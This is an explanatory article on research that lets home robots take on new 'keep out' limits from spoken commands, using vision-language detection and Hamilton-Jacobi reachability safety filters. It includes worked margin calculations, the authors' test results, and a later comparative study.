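# Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues on updating robot safety constraints from natural language feedback

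## What problem does the work address, and what is a reachability-based safety filter?

A robot that cleans or carries things around a house usually navigates with a map that it builds from its own sensors. The map marks walls and furniture as obstacles and flat surfaces as free floor. Because a rug is flat, the robot will plan a route across it, even if the rug was expensive and its owner wants no wheels on it. The robot can't learn this limit by measuring the rug's shape, because the limit comes from what the rug means to a person. Santos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, call such a limit a semantic constraint. They built a system that lets the owner add one by describing it in a sentence while the robot is driving.

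Leonardo Santos, Zirui Li, Lasse Peters, Somil Bansal and Andrea Bajcsy posted a preprint of the paper in September 2024 and published the final version at ICRA, a large annual robotics conference, in Atlanta in May 2025. Santos, from the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, worked on it as a summer scholar at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, supervised by Bansal and Bajcsy. Bajcsy is an assistant professor there and, according to Carnegie Mellon, leads its Interactive and Trustworthy Robotics Lab. According to her speaker biography for a summer school at KTH, a Swedish university, she received her doctorate from Berkeley in 2022 and early-career awards from the American research funders DARPA and the National Science Foundation in 2025.

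### A failure set that nobody can write down in advance

Engineers who design safe controllers start from a failure set F, the set of states the robot must never enter. For an indoor robot, the obvious F is every position inside a wall or a piece of furniture, which the engineers can get from a floor plan. They then compute a controller that keeps the robot out of F. If F never changes, they do this once, before deployment, so the computation time hardly matters.

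This arrangement works poorly in homes and warehouses. Santos and colleagues mention a workout area that is off limits during exercise, a coffee spill, and a stretch of warehouse floor behind caution tape. None of these is on a floor plan, and some arise only on the day they matter. Whether a robot should avoid a rug also depends on the owner. A year after the preprint, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) described the same problem in *From Words to Safety*, using the example of a homeowner who does not want the vacuum under a standing desk. They write that established methods "presuppose fixed safety specifications".

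Santos and colleagues therefore let F grow during deployment. It begins with the physical obstacles, and the person may add to it at any time. The robot has to stay out of F at all times while following its nominal planner, the controller that pursues the task, as closely as possible. It can't always stay out of F, since it may already be on the rug when the owner first mentions it. At best, a method can make the robot respect the new limit shortly after the owner speaks, with a delay that depends on computing time.

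### Earlier ways of telling a robot what to avoid

Other researchers had already noticed that people cannot program every limit by hand. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, inferred the limits from how an expert behaves. Suppose the expert steers a robot the long way round a rug. If the expert takes the most efficient route allowed, every more efficient route must break some rule. The method samples these more efficient routes, divides the space into cells, and solves for a set of forbidden cells that touches every sampled route and none of the demonstrated ones. It has to know what objective the expert was optimising and how the robot moves, and it needs the demonstrations beforehand. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, reduce the number of demonstrations needed by choosing start and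 goal points for which a new one would be informative. Someone still has to give demonstrations, which is a lot of work for a person who only wants to keep the robot off the rug for one evening.

Specifying constraints in language takes less effort. Pan, Chou and Berenson (2023), in *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators*, trained a language model to turn commands into temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always avoid A" or "reach B before C" that planning software can use. The translator was right 75% of the time with at most 12 human-written annotations, and about 95% of the time with large hand-labelled datasets. However, each symbol stands for a region that somebody has already outlined, so the translator can handle a command about the green room, which has a symbol, but not one about a rug that nobody has marked. Sakano, Harrington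 and Xu (2026), in *From Language to Logic*, report that most methods based on temporal logic still depend on region labels fixed in advance.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues connected sentences to what an agent observes as it learns by trial and reward. In 2021 they collected over 3,000 written constraints, including one against walking on water after walking on grass, and trained a network to mark the forbidden places in the agent's view. Their agent broke fewer rules than the alternatives they tried. But the training keeps violations low only on average, which may be good enough for keeping a robot off a rug but would be a poor way to keep it away from a staircase. They left the stricter goal of zero violations to later work.

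Santos and colleagues wanted to use the sentence and the camera image as inputs to a controller with a worst-case guarantee. They based the guarantee on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a control theory method that predates this work on language.

### How reachability finds the point of no return

A safety system must act before the robot enters F, so checking whether the robot is in F now is not enough. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of a car approaching stopped traffic at high speed. If the car accelerates, it won't hit anything immediately, but a few moments later braking can no longer prevent a crash. Reachability analysis determines how early the system must act.

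The calculation needs a model of the motion, with three kinds of quantity in it. The state s is what one must know about the robot to predict where it goes next: here its position (x, y) and its heading θ. The control a is what the robot chooses, namely its forward speed v and its turning rate ω. The disturbance d is what it does not choose, such as slipping wheels or errors in the model itself. Nobody knows the disturbance in advance, but the engineer assumes a bound on its size. Santos and colleagues use these equations, in which a dot means a rate of change:

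ẋ = v cos θ + d₁,  ẏ = v sin θ + d₂,  θ̇ = ω

The robot drives only in the direction it faces, and the disturbance pushes it sideways, forwards or back.

In symbols, F = {s : g(s) ≤ 0}, where g can be the distance from the robot to the nearest forbidden place, counted as negative inside it. For example, g is 0.5 when the robot is half a metre from the rug, zero at the edge, and negative on the rug.

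The central object is the safety value function V. One can picture it as the result of a game. One player picks the control and the other picks the disturbance, both within their bounds, and the score is the smallest value that g takes along the way, which is to say the robot's closest approach to F. The first player wants a high score and the second a low one. V(s) is the score when both play perfectly from state s:

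V(s) = min over disturbance strategies, max over controls, of the smallest g along the path

The disturbance player may react to the robot's control at each instant, but not to future controls. Real disturbances, such as a slippery floor, don't observe the robot in this way. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the assumption is used because, whatever control the robot picks, a guarantee must hold against the worst possible disturbance for that control.

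A computer finds V by working backward in time. With no time left to move, the closest approach is simply the present distance, so the calculation starts from V = g. Then it steps back by a short interval Δ and updates every state:

new V(s) = the smaller of g(s) and [max over a, min over d, of old V at the state reached after Δ]

The bracket is the best margin the robot can still secure from the next moment on. Taking the smaller of the two numbers records that the worst margin of a path can never be better than the margin right now. As Δ shrinks, the repeated update becomes the equation that Santos and colleagues solve:

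min{ ∂V/∂τ + H, g − V } = 0, with V = g at τ = 0 and H = max over a, min over d, of ∇V · f(s, a, d)

Here τ is time, which runs backward from zero, f is the equations of motion, and ∇V is the gradient of V, which points in the direction in which safety improves fastest. The calculation can stop once further steps back in time no longer change V, and the resulting V covers the whole future.

All states with V(s) ≤ 0 make up the backward reachable tube, or unsafe set. From these states, even the best control can't guarantee that the robot will stay out of F. The tube always contains F itself and usually a margin around it. Bansal and colleagues distinguish it from the backward reachable set, which is based only on where the robot could be at the end of the time considered. That set could miss a robot that crosses the rug and leaves it before time runs out, whereas the tube accounts for entry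 at any moment.

A theorem guarantees that the sign of V separates safe from unsafe states, but its conditions were corrected only recently. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) proves it for games of finite length under two conditions that earlier statements often left out. F must include its own edge, and the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a set without gaps or dents. In the paper's counterexample, the disturbance can be +1 or −1 but nothing in between, and V is zero at a state from which the controller can escape. The rug robot meets both conditions, because its disturbance ranges over a full interval and is added to the velocity. Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners need to worry much about the issue.

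With V in hand, the safety filter is a short rule:

- If V(s) > 0, the nominal planner drives.
- If V(s) ≤ 0, the filter drives, with the control that makes ∇V · f(s, a, d) as large as possible against the worst disturbance.

The rule does not depend on how the planner works, so the planner can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. In their experiments, Santos and colleagues had the filter take over slightly early, at a small positive V, to allow for delays in the network and the motors.

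The guarantee holds only if the robot moves as the equations describe, the disturbance stays within its bound, and F is right. The mathematics provides no way to check F. Bansal and colleagues call computation the method's main challenge, because the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million states for the three variables used here and would have a trillion for six. The robot model is therefore kept simple, which matters especially when F may change in the middle of a drive and V has to change with it.

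### The edge of a rug, worked through

The following example of the tube uses the bounds from the paper's simulations, but Santos and colleagues do not report it. The robot is a point heading straight at the long edge of a rug, with nothing else nearby. Its speed is between 0.1 and 1 m/s, it turns at most 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per second, and the disturbance is at most 0.1 m/s in each direction. (The paper gives the disturbance in metres, but the term is added to a velocity.)

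It cannot stop, because its lowest speed is 0.1 m/s. The best it can do is to drop to that speed and turn as hard as possible, left or right. A quarter turn brings it parallel to the edge and takes π/2 ≈ 1.57 seconds. During the turn its own motion carries it forward by

∫ 0.1 cos t dt from 0 to π/2 = 0.10 m

and the worst disturbance, pushing toward the rug all the while, adds 0.1 × 1.57 ≈ 0.16 m. Together that makes 0.26 m. The robot then keeps turning and speeds up to 1 m/s, since driving now takes it away from the rug. For another tenth of a second the disturbance still wins, but this costs only half a centimetre. The tube therefore begins about 0.26 m before the edge. A robot one metre away and facing the rug has g = 1 but V ≈ 0.74.

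With the same numbers, the backward calculation starts with a tube that covers only the rug. With a lookahead of half a second, the tube extends 0.10 m beyond the rug's edge, and with a full second it extends 0.18 m. Beyond a lookahead of about 1.7 seconds, the tube stops growing and V no longer changes.

This applies to a robot facing the rug. A robot driving parallel to the edge needs a margin of only about half a centimetre, and one facing directly away needs none. Because the same spot can be safe or unsafe depending on the robot's heading, a strip of fixed width around the rug would not have the same effect. A strip 0.26 m wide would be safe, but it would also forbid much harmless driving along the edge.

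The robot avoids the rug mostly by slowing down. If it turned just as hard but stayed at 1 m/s, it would move about 1.16 m toward the rug before getting clear. The model assumes that speed can change instantly, so a heavy robot would need more room than the model predicts.

For the physical robot, Santos and colleagues changed the speed range to 0–0.5 m/s so that it could stop. With the other bounds unchanged, this shrinks the head-on margin to roughly 0.17 m. The robot still needs some margin because the assumed disturbance keeps pushing it toward the rug even when it is stationary, so it has to turn around and drive away.

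The same rug thus produces different tubes for two slightly different robots, which complicates learning from demonstrations. A careful demonstrator stays out of the tube as well as off the rug, so the demonstrations may reveal only the tube. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), which Bajcsy co-wrote, makes this point. A limit learned this way depends on the demonstrating robot's speed and turning circle, so it could be wrong for another robot. An owner who says "don't drive over the rug" specifies the failure set itself, and the computer can work out the tube for whichever robot is in use.

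## How does a sentence become a new limit on the robot's motion?

The robot begins with a failure set F that contains only physical obstacles. Santos and colleagues get F from SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), a program that maps obstacles using the robot's sensors while tracking the robot's position. The computer uses F to compute the safety value function V before the drive, when there is plenty of time. Then somebody says, "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape." The map shows open floor there, so V classifies the area as safe.

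### From the sentence to a patch of floor

The sentence goes to OWLv2, a vision-language model (VLM) that draws boxes around the things a text describes. Minderer, Gritsenko and Houlsby (2023), in *Scaling Open-Vocabulary Object Detection*, trained it on images from the web. An older detector drew the training boxes, and the labels were sequences of up to ten consecutive words from the text that accompanied each image. OWLv2 can therefore respond to phrases that aren't on a predefined list of categories, such as "caution tape".

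The model first proposes boxes around anything that looks like an object, without using the text, and then scores how well each box matches the text. The text therefore affects which box is chosen, but not where its edges are. A bare patch of floor inside a ring of tape doesn't look much like an object, so the best match is probably a box around the tape.

Santos and colleagues give OWLv2 the current camera image and the text of all commands so far, so a command about a coffee spill still applies when the robot turns a corner ten minutes later and the spill comes into view.

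The next step is to find the place on the floor that corresponds to the box. The robot's camera records a distance for every pixel as well as a colour. If a pixel lies p pixels to the right of the image centre and its depth is z, the point it shows lies

X = p · z / L

to the right of the camera's line of sight, where L is the focal length in pixels. Suppose L is 600 and a piece of tape appears 150 pixels right of centre at a depth of 2 m. The tape is then 0.5 m to the right. The vertical pixel position gives the height in the same way. The robot's position and heading on the SLAM map turn the result into map coordinates, and dropping the height leaves a point on the floor.

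A rectangle around a line of tape also contains pixels that show what is above, below and behind it. Some of these pixels may show free floor several metres beyond the tape, and projecting them would close off that floor too. Santos and colleagues therefore use only pixels that show points within a set distance of the robot. This means the far side of a large taped area enters F only when the robot comes near it, so a single sentence may enlarge F many times during a drive.

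Each enlargement follows the same rule:

F(t+1) = F(t) ∪ (projected boxes)

The symbol ∪ means union, so the new F contains every place already in F and every place under a new box. The new g, the distance to the nearest forbidden place, is the smaller of the old g and the distance to the new region.

Even within the distance limit, a box usually covers more floor than the object does. A round rug appears as an ellipse in the image, and an ellipse fills only 79% of the rectangle around it, so the bare floor in the corners enters F too. Santos and colleagues suggest that future work should use semantic segmentation, which outlines an object pixel by pixel. The looser box helps with the caution tape, though, because it covers much of the floor inside the tape, which an exact outline would leave open. Feng and colleagues noticed a similar accidental benefit with commands about going beneath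 a table. The method can't represent "beneath", but it projects the table's whole box onto the ground, which keeps the robot out from under the table and often off nearby floor that the owner would have allowed.

### Recomputing V while the robot drives

Once F has grown, the safety filter needs a new V, calculated for the tape and the walls together. Computing a separate V for the tape and using the smaller of its value and the old one at each state can fail when obstacles are close together. A robot might be able to dodge the tape only by turning left and a wall only by turning right. Both values are then positive, although the robot can't avoid both obstacles. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, a 2026 paper on robots that discover obstacles as they drive, reports that combining separate safety functions this way gave an over-optimistic and unsafe result.

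The standard calculation begins with V = g and works backward in time until V stops changing. Santos and colleagues begin instead with the V they already have, which engineers call a warm start. The first backward step lowers V to the new g wherever g is smaller, and later steps account for the room the robot needs to turn away. Suppose the robot faces a rug from one metre away, and V was 2 there before the owner mentioned the rug. The first step lowers it to 1, and the following steps bring it down to about 0.74, where it stays. In a room down the corridor, the old V is still correct because the walls are a nearer threat than the rug.

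*An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that skips the unaffected part of the map. Its list of states to update starts with those where the map has changed and their neighbours on the grid. After each backward step, the algorithm drops the states whose value stayed the same and adds the neighbours of the rest. It stops when the list is empty.

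They tested the algorithm with the same robot model and bounds that Santos and colleagues later used in simulation. With a simulated camera, recomputing V from scratch took 46 or 52 seconds on average, depending on the planner. A warm start over the whole grid took 26 or 12 seconds, and the local version, which updates fewer states, took less than one second. The warm start alone made the calculation roughly two or four times as fast, and updating fewer states made it faster by a further factor of about 44 or 14. Santos and colleagues cite this speedup as their reason for using a warm start, although the formula they print specifies only the starting value.

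Even a fast update takes longer than the robot can wait between steering commands, so the planner and the filter keep steering the robot with the latest available V while OWLv2 and the reachability calculation run in parallel on a graphics processor. The filter intervenes slightly early, but that margin is too small to cover a whole update. A robot driving toward the rug at 1 m/s, for example, would use up a 0.1 m margin in a tenth of a second.

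Many engineers would not attempt this calculation during a drive. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls the grid-based version impractical for real-time use because, strictly speaking, every new observation requires a new solution. The calculation is feasible here because the model has only three state variables. For limits that arrive and change during deployment, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) pursues an alternative in which a single learned model gives V for any arrangement of disk-shaped obstacles without retraining.

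### What a warm start guarantees

Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, proved that if the calculation runs until V stops changing, the final V is at or below the true V, whatever the starting values. Starting from an old solution may therefore make the unsafe set too large, but not too small, which would be dangerous. They also proved that when F grows, as it does when an owner adds a limit, a warm start from the old V gives exactly the right answer.

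When F grows, a calculation that starts from the old V still ends at the true new V. New forbidden places can only reduce the robot's closest approach, so the old V is at or above the true new V everywhere. The backward step takes maxima and minima of its input, so a higher input never gives a lower output. A calculation that started at the true new V would stay there, so one that starts at or above it can't end below it. It can't end above it either, because the first step caps V at g, where the standard calculation starts, and from there V can't finish higher than the standard result, which is the true new V.

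When F shrinks, the old V is at or below the true one, and the calculation has to raise it. Herbert and colleagues proved that every intermediate V then lies between the old V and the true one. V may stop rising before it reaches the true one, and the robot then keeps avoiding some floor that is now free. They could make this happen only with rather unnatural starting values, and almost all their trials reached the true V.

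Without local updating, a warm start may save little time. In their timings for a simple model with two state variables, the calculation after F grew took 6.0 seconds with a warm start and 6.4 without. After F shrank, it took 9.3 seconds with a warm start and 6.0 without.

Whether the robot is safe during the calculation also depends on whether F grows or shrinks. Bajcsy and colleagues studied a robot entering an unknown building and counted all unseen space as an obstacle. New observations could only turn forbidden space into free space, so F shrank. The old V stayed safe however late the update arrived, and a delay only made the robot take some detours.

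A spoken command makes F grow, so a delay is dangerous. Until the calculation finishes, the filter relies on a V that is too high near the tape. Using a half-finished result helps only in part. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) shows that each step from an over-optimistic start makes the result "less unsafe", but still not safe. For the rug, calculating half a second ahead gives only 0.10 m of the 0.26 m margin that a robot facing it needs. Santos and colleagues thus get an exact answer at the end of each update, but during the update their robot lacks the protection that the exploring robot had.

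### A rule that only adds

The update rule cannot remove a place from F. If somebody takes the tape down at noon, the robot will still avoid the spot in the evening. An engineer could delete the region by hand, but OWLv2 would still get the command with every image, so any leftover tape could bring the region back.

The owner also couldn't lift the restriction by saying "You can drive over the rug again." The system treats every box as forbidden, so it would probably put another box around the rug named in the sentence. According to *What "Not" to Detect* (2025), current vision-language models often treat negated descriptions as affirmative.

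False detections also stay in F. OWLv2 searches each image for everything the owner has ever mentioned, and most images contain none of it. If the model drew a false box in one image out of a hundred, independently each time, the chance of at least one false box in a hundred images would be 63%. The real figure would differ because successive images resemble each other, but a single error could permanently close off a doorway.

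Requests for absent objects are a known difficulty. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) tested methods that search a robot's stored observations for a named object. When the object was absent, the methods without a visual check almost always returned a false match. Checking the candidates with SAM3, a segmentation model, cut the false-match rate to about 8%. OWLv2 should do better than the unchecked methods because it can return no box when every score is low.

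Other designs make it easier to remove a limit. Feng and colleagues keep a list of active instructions and a separate map for each, so removing an instruction could also remove its region. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a language model that edits the list of features a robot considers when planning, and can remove one after a correction such as "Ignore what I said about the bowl". Over a series of five corrections, a method that could only add features got worse as irrelevant ones accumulated.

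But those features are preferences that the robot weighs against each other, and the removal step made the wrong edit in 4 of 105 trials. In a safety filter, such a mistake could let the robot back onto the floor behind the caution tape. Only adding constraints is more cautious, though the robot may eventually run out of places to go. Warm starting would still allow removal, since the old V remains safe while F shrinks.

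### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee covers only how F limits the robot's motion, not whether F is correct. If F contains every place the person wants the robot to avoid, staying out of F respects the person's wishes, and any extra floor in F only causes detours. But if F leaves out part of the rug, the filter may let the robot drive onto that part while V remains positive.

In addition to the conditions on the robot's motion and the disturbance, the robot must still be outside the enlarged unsafe set when the new V is ready, as Santos and colleagues state. This timing condition is demanding. In one of their tests, an update took three seconds. In that time, a robot driving at 1 m/s and pushed forward by the worst disturbance covers 3.3 m, and it needs another 0.26 m to turn away. It is therefore certain to avoid the rug only if it is at least about 3.6 m away when the update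 begins. At the physical robot's top speed of 0.5 m/s, the same delay would require about 2 m.

If the distance limit on pixels were shorter than 3.6 m, a robot at full speed might reach the rug before the update finished, even if the owner had spoken before the drive began. A robot inside the unsafe set still gets the control that leads out of it fastest, but it is not guaranteed to stay off the rug.

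No theorem guarantees that F covers what the person meant, which depends largely on OWLv2. Bajcsy and colleagues had assumed perfect perception within the sensor's range and left errors to later work. In practice, a detector reports a box only if its score passes a threshold, and the score depends on more than whether the object is there. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, tested OWL-ViT, the predecessor of OWLv2. Its scores averaged 0.085 for objects that took up little of the image and 0.279 for large ones.

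Distant tape takes up little of the image, so the detector may miss it until the robot is close, leaving less time for the update. A lower threshold would catch the tape sooner but would also admit more false boxes, and the union rule keeps them all. The detector may also miss some kinds of object more often than others. *DASH* (2025) used OWLv2 to check that images did not contain a named object. People who inspected a sample of those images found the object in 5.2% of them, and most of the errors came from a few categories. An owner whose rug falls into such a category would get no warning. Santos and colleagues recommend calibrating the VLM's output in future work, so that the inferred limits have their own assurances.

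## How well did it work in the authors' tests and in later ones?

Santos and colleagues tested four versions of their robot to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the safety filter. All four use the same nominal planner. Plan-SLAM is the planner alone, with only the obstacles that SLAM detects. Safe-SLAM adds a safety filter for those obstacles. Plan-Lang has no filter, but its map includes the regions that OWLv2 finds from the owner's command. Safe-Lang, the full method, has a safety filter that covers both the obstacles and those regions.

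Bajcsy and colleagues built two scenes in Habitat 3.0, a simulator of furnished homes. The first is a living room with a home gym in one corner, made up of a floor mat and barbells, and the command is "Avoid the free weights area". The second is a hallway with an expensive rug in the middle of the floor, and the command is "Don't drive over the rug". For the physical test, they told a LoCoBot, a small wheeled research robot, to avoid an area surrounded by caution tape. In all three tests, the robot got the command at the start of the drive.

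### Driving past a mat, a rug and caution tape

Only Safe-Lang respected both the physical obstacles and the semantic constraint, and it did so in all three scenes.

| Method | Home gym, cost to goal | Hallway, cost to goal | Caution tape, time to goal | Respected all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-SLAM | 1.83 | 3.39 | 17.6 s | No |
| Safe-SLAM | 1.95 | 3.40 | Not reported | No |
| Plan-Lang | Collision | 3.19 | Collision | No |
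| Safe-Lang | 2.10 | 4.06 | 26.2 s | Yes |

The cost to goal is based on the robot's distance from its goal, averaged over the drive, so detours and hesitation raise it. Safe-Lang's was 15% higher than Plan-SLAM's in the home gym and 20% higher in the hallway. The physical robot took 8.5 seconds (48%) longer with Safe-Lang. Some of this is unavoidable, because Plan-SLAM took a shortcut through the forbidden area.

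The home gym figures also contain some noise. Safe-SLAM's filter never intervened there, yet its cost was 0.12 higher than Plan-SLAM's. The gap between Plan-SLAM and Safe-Lang is 0.27, so part of it may be noise rather than an effect of avoiding the mat.

In the hallway, Safe-Lang's filter was in control for 62% of the drive, compared with 12% for Safe-SLAM's. The planner was apparently still planning routes across the rug for much of the time. Safe-Lang's filter was in control for 24% of the drive in the home gym and 29% in the caution tape test.

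Planning took longer with the filter in the hallway but not in the home gym, though Santos and colleagues write that the filter does not significantly increase planning time. In the home gym, Safe-Lang took 0.105 seconds on average to choose an action, and Plan-Lang, which has no filter, took 0.115. In the hallway, Safe-Lang took 0.172 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 17 cm, and Plan-Lang took 0.056.

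### Why the planner failed with the same information

Plan-Lang accounted for the mat and the rug but still failed in both simulated scenes. In the home gym, it found no path around the mat and collided. In the hallway, it slowed down, had no alternatives left and drove over the rug, which is why its cost to goal was the lowest of the four.

The planner samples many sequences of controls and simulates where each would take the robot. It scores each sequence by the distance to the goal plus a large penalty for entering a forbidden area, and favours low scores. The penalty is zero outside that area, however close the robot is. A path that ends just short of the rug, with no room left to turn, therefore incurs no penalty until the planner simulates further ahead.

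Once the robot is too close, every sampled path may cross the rug. The penalty then no longer rules any of them out, and the planner may choose between them by their distance to the goal. This would explain what happened in the hallway. The simulated robot couldn't stop and wait for a better option. The planner also assumes no disturbance, so a path it expects to clear the rug narrowly may cross it.

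The safety filter avoids these problems because V already accounts for the room the robot needs to turn, and because the filter never trades off avoiding the rug against reaching the goal.

On the physical robot, Plan-Lang planned a route around the caution tape but then hit a physical obstacle. Santos and colleagues did not report a Safe-SLAM run in that test. They also showed the full method on video with a coffee spill next to the tape, and in a room with the command to avoid "the dog toys and the laundry", but they gave no measurements for either.

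### Changing the words and the timing

People describe the same thing differently, so Santos and colleagues tried four wordings in each simulated scene. They compared the region the robot had added by the end of the drive with the true region from the simulator.

In the home gym, the area of the inferred region depended strongly on the wording. For "floormat and weights", the region was 0.83 times as large as the true one, but for "exercise station" it was 4.04 times as large and covered most of the room. In the hallway, "carpet", "rug", "expensive rug" and "rug in the hallway" all gave an area close to the true one.

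They also measured overlap by dividing the area the two regions share by the area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. The scores were fairly low in both scenes. They attribute this to the distance limit on pixels, which leaves out parts of the region that the robot never approaches. They found that these omissions did little harm, since the robot mostly needs information about the floor nearby.

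The distance limit can't be the whole explanation. A region 4.04 times as large as the true one can't score above 0.25, even if it covers the true region completely. In the hallway the total area was about right, so the robot must have included about as much floor outside the rug as the amount of rug it left out. For example, if the inferred region is as large as the rug but a third of it lies elsewhere, the score is 0.5, and the filter would let the robot drive over a third of the rug.

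The main driving tests used one wording per scene, and did not use the vague phrase "exercise station" for the home gym. If an owner used that phrase, the robot might no longer have a route through the living room.

In the timing test, the robot received the command "Avoid the floor mat and weights" 6, 9 or 12 seconds into a drive through the home gym. Updating V took three seconds in this test. When the command came at 9 seconds, Plan-Lang slowed down but couldn't turn away in time, whereas Safe-Lang avoided the mat. At 12 seconds, the command came too late for Safe-Lang as well. The robot entered part of the forbidden area, and the filter then steered it out as fast as it could.

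### How much three scenes can show

The measured drives cover two simulated scenes and one physical one, each with a fixed start and goal. Santos and colleagues do not give the number of runs. Their tables show a spread for planning time but none for cost or travel time, so each result may come from a single drive. If so, a method that worked only half the time would still have a one in eight chance of passing all three scenes.

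They also wrote the commands themselves and didn't run a user study, so their tests can't show whether owners would phrase commands in a way that OWLv2 handles well or give them early enough. An owner may only think of the rug when the robot is about to drive onto it, which is when the method helps least.

The tests do support the narrower conclusion that the filter kept the robot off the rug, since the robot crossed it with the same planner and command but no filter. The reachability theory gives a good reason to expect this result.

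For future work, the published paper proposes calibrating the VLM, outlining objects more exactly, and developing a reach-avoid variant of the filter. The current filter only keeps the robot out of F, so the robot could circle in front of the rug forever and still satisfy it. A reach-avoid calculation finds the states from which the robot can reach its goal while staying out of F. This could help in scenes like the hallway, where the filter and the planner conflicted for much of the drive.

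### A later comparison with more instructions

Feng and colleagues, including Somil Bansal, who co-supervised the earlier paper, ran a larger test in November 2025. They used 12 simulated indoor and outdoor environments and ran each instruction five times with random variations. They compared their method with Safe-Lang and Safe-Geom, a filter that accounts only for physical obstacles. A run ended after 35 seconds if the robot had not reached its goal.

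They replaced Safe-Lang's reachability filter with their own filter, so the comparison mainly tests perception. It does not involve the three-second update of V or the worst-case guarantee. The simulated sensors had no noise.

The table below shows how often each method followed the instruction for the whole run. Feng and colleagues list Safe-Lang as not applicable to the last four types.

| Type of instruction | Runs per method | Feng and colleagues | Safe-Lang | Safe-Geom |
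|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of an area ("avoid rugs") | 20 | 100% | 70% | 25% |
| Don't go beneath something | 25 | 100% | 96% | 80% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 100% | – | 0% |
| Slow down near something | 30 | 93% | – | 17% |
| Several of these combined | 15 | 93% | – | 33% |
| Vague requests | 10 | 100% | – | 0% |

The first row covers staying away from clothes, plants, rugs and a swimming pool, the task Safe-Lang was designed for. Safe-Lang broke the limit in 6 of 20 runs. In another 9 runs (45%), its forbidden region was so large that the robot ran out of time, which happened with the newer method in only one run (5%). If the runs that timed out were otherwise safe, as the figures for the other instruction types imply, Safe-Lang reached the goal safely in about 25% of runs and the newer method in about 90%.

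The time-outs fit the method's known flaws, since it draws boxes that are too large and never removes them. The six violations are harder to explain, and Feng and colleagues do not discuss them. OWLv2 may have missed the object or detected it only when the robot was very close. Such violations are more worrying than time-outs, because a reachability filter wouldn't have prevented them if the object was missing from F.

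Safe-Lang did much better with instructions about going beneath trees, tables and ladders, where its oversized boxes happen to help. It kept to the limit in 96% of runs and succeeded in 80%, while the newer method succeeded in 92%.

The newer method gets its outlines from two segmentation models. ClipSeg finds the pixels that match a phrase but draws blurry edges, while Mask2Former divides the image into regions with accurate edges. The method keeps the Mask2Former regions that overlap enough with the pixels ClipSeg found, then merges the depth measurements from many images into a 3D model of the object.

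They also tried all three methods on a physical robot in a cluttered office, with the instruction "Don't go under the standing desk". With Safe-Geom, the robot tried to take a shortcut under the desk. Safe-Lang marked too much of the floor as off-limits, and the run timed out. With the newer method, the robot reached the goal without going under the desk.

### More kinds of limit, and a weaker guarantee

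Feng and colleagues use GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to turn each instruction into a short form with fields for the type of limit, the object, the distance to keep, and the maximum speed and turning rate. In 60 attempts, GPT-4o filled in the form correctly 52 times and asked the user for clarification the other 8 times. Safe-Lang lacks this useful option, so OWLv2 cannot check what the owner meant by "exercise station".

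A speed limit requires a different robot model. In Santos and colleagues' model, the robot chooses its speed at each instant, so F can include places but not speeds. The newer model makes speed a fourth state variable, which the robot changes by accelerating or braking, so F can also include states in which the robot drives too fast.

For a vague request such as "be extra careful near stairs", the method can combine a place with a speed limit by taking the larger of two margins:

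margin = max(distance to the area, speed limit − speed)

Suppose the speed limit near the stairs is 0.3 m/s and the robot is half a metre inside the area, a distance of −0.5. At 0.2 m/s the margin is max(−0.5, 0.1) = 0.1, so the robot is safe. At 0.6 m/s it is max(−0.5, −0.3) = −0.3, so the robot is in F. Outside the area the distance is positive, so the robot may drive at any speed.

A fourth variable would make a grid calculation far slower, so Feng and colleagues don't use a grid. At every control step, their filter samples 50 control sequences, simulates each one for a short time and scores it by its smallest margin. It then samples again around the best one. If the planner's action leaves a margin above 0.25 m, the robot's radius, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot follows the safest sequence found. This takes about 2 milliseconds, so a new limit takes effect as soon as the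 perception system has located it.

The filter loses the formal safety guarantee because it checks only a short time ahead, and a robot that is safe for that long might still be heading for a state where it can't stay safe. The filter also assumes that the robot moves exactly as predicted, with no disturbance. Feng and colleagues argue that the short lookahead rarely matters because their robot can stop quickly. With their bounds, braking from the top speed of 1.5 m/s takes half a second and 0.375 m. The argument is reasonable for a slow indoor robot that can stand still, but it wouldn't apply to the simulated robot of Santos and colleagues, which is always moving.

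The robot also reached its goal least often when requests were vague, in only 60% of runs, though it never violated those requests. Half of the failures occurred because regions were too large, and half because a filter kept overriding the planner even though a route existed.

### When nobody states the rule

All these methods depend on someone noticing the danger and mentioning it. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, February 2026) presented CORE, a system in which a VLM works out the rules from camera images. Its general instructions explain how to recognise hazards but do not mention the particular place or its rules.

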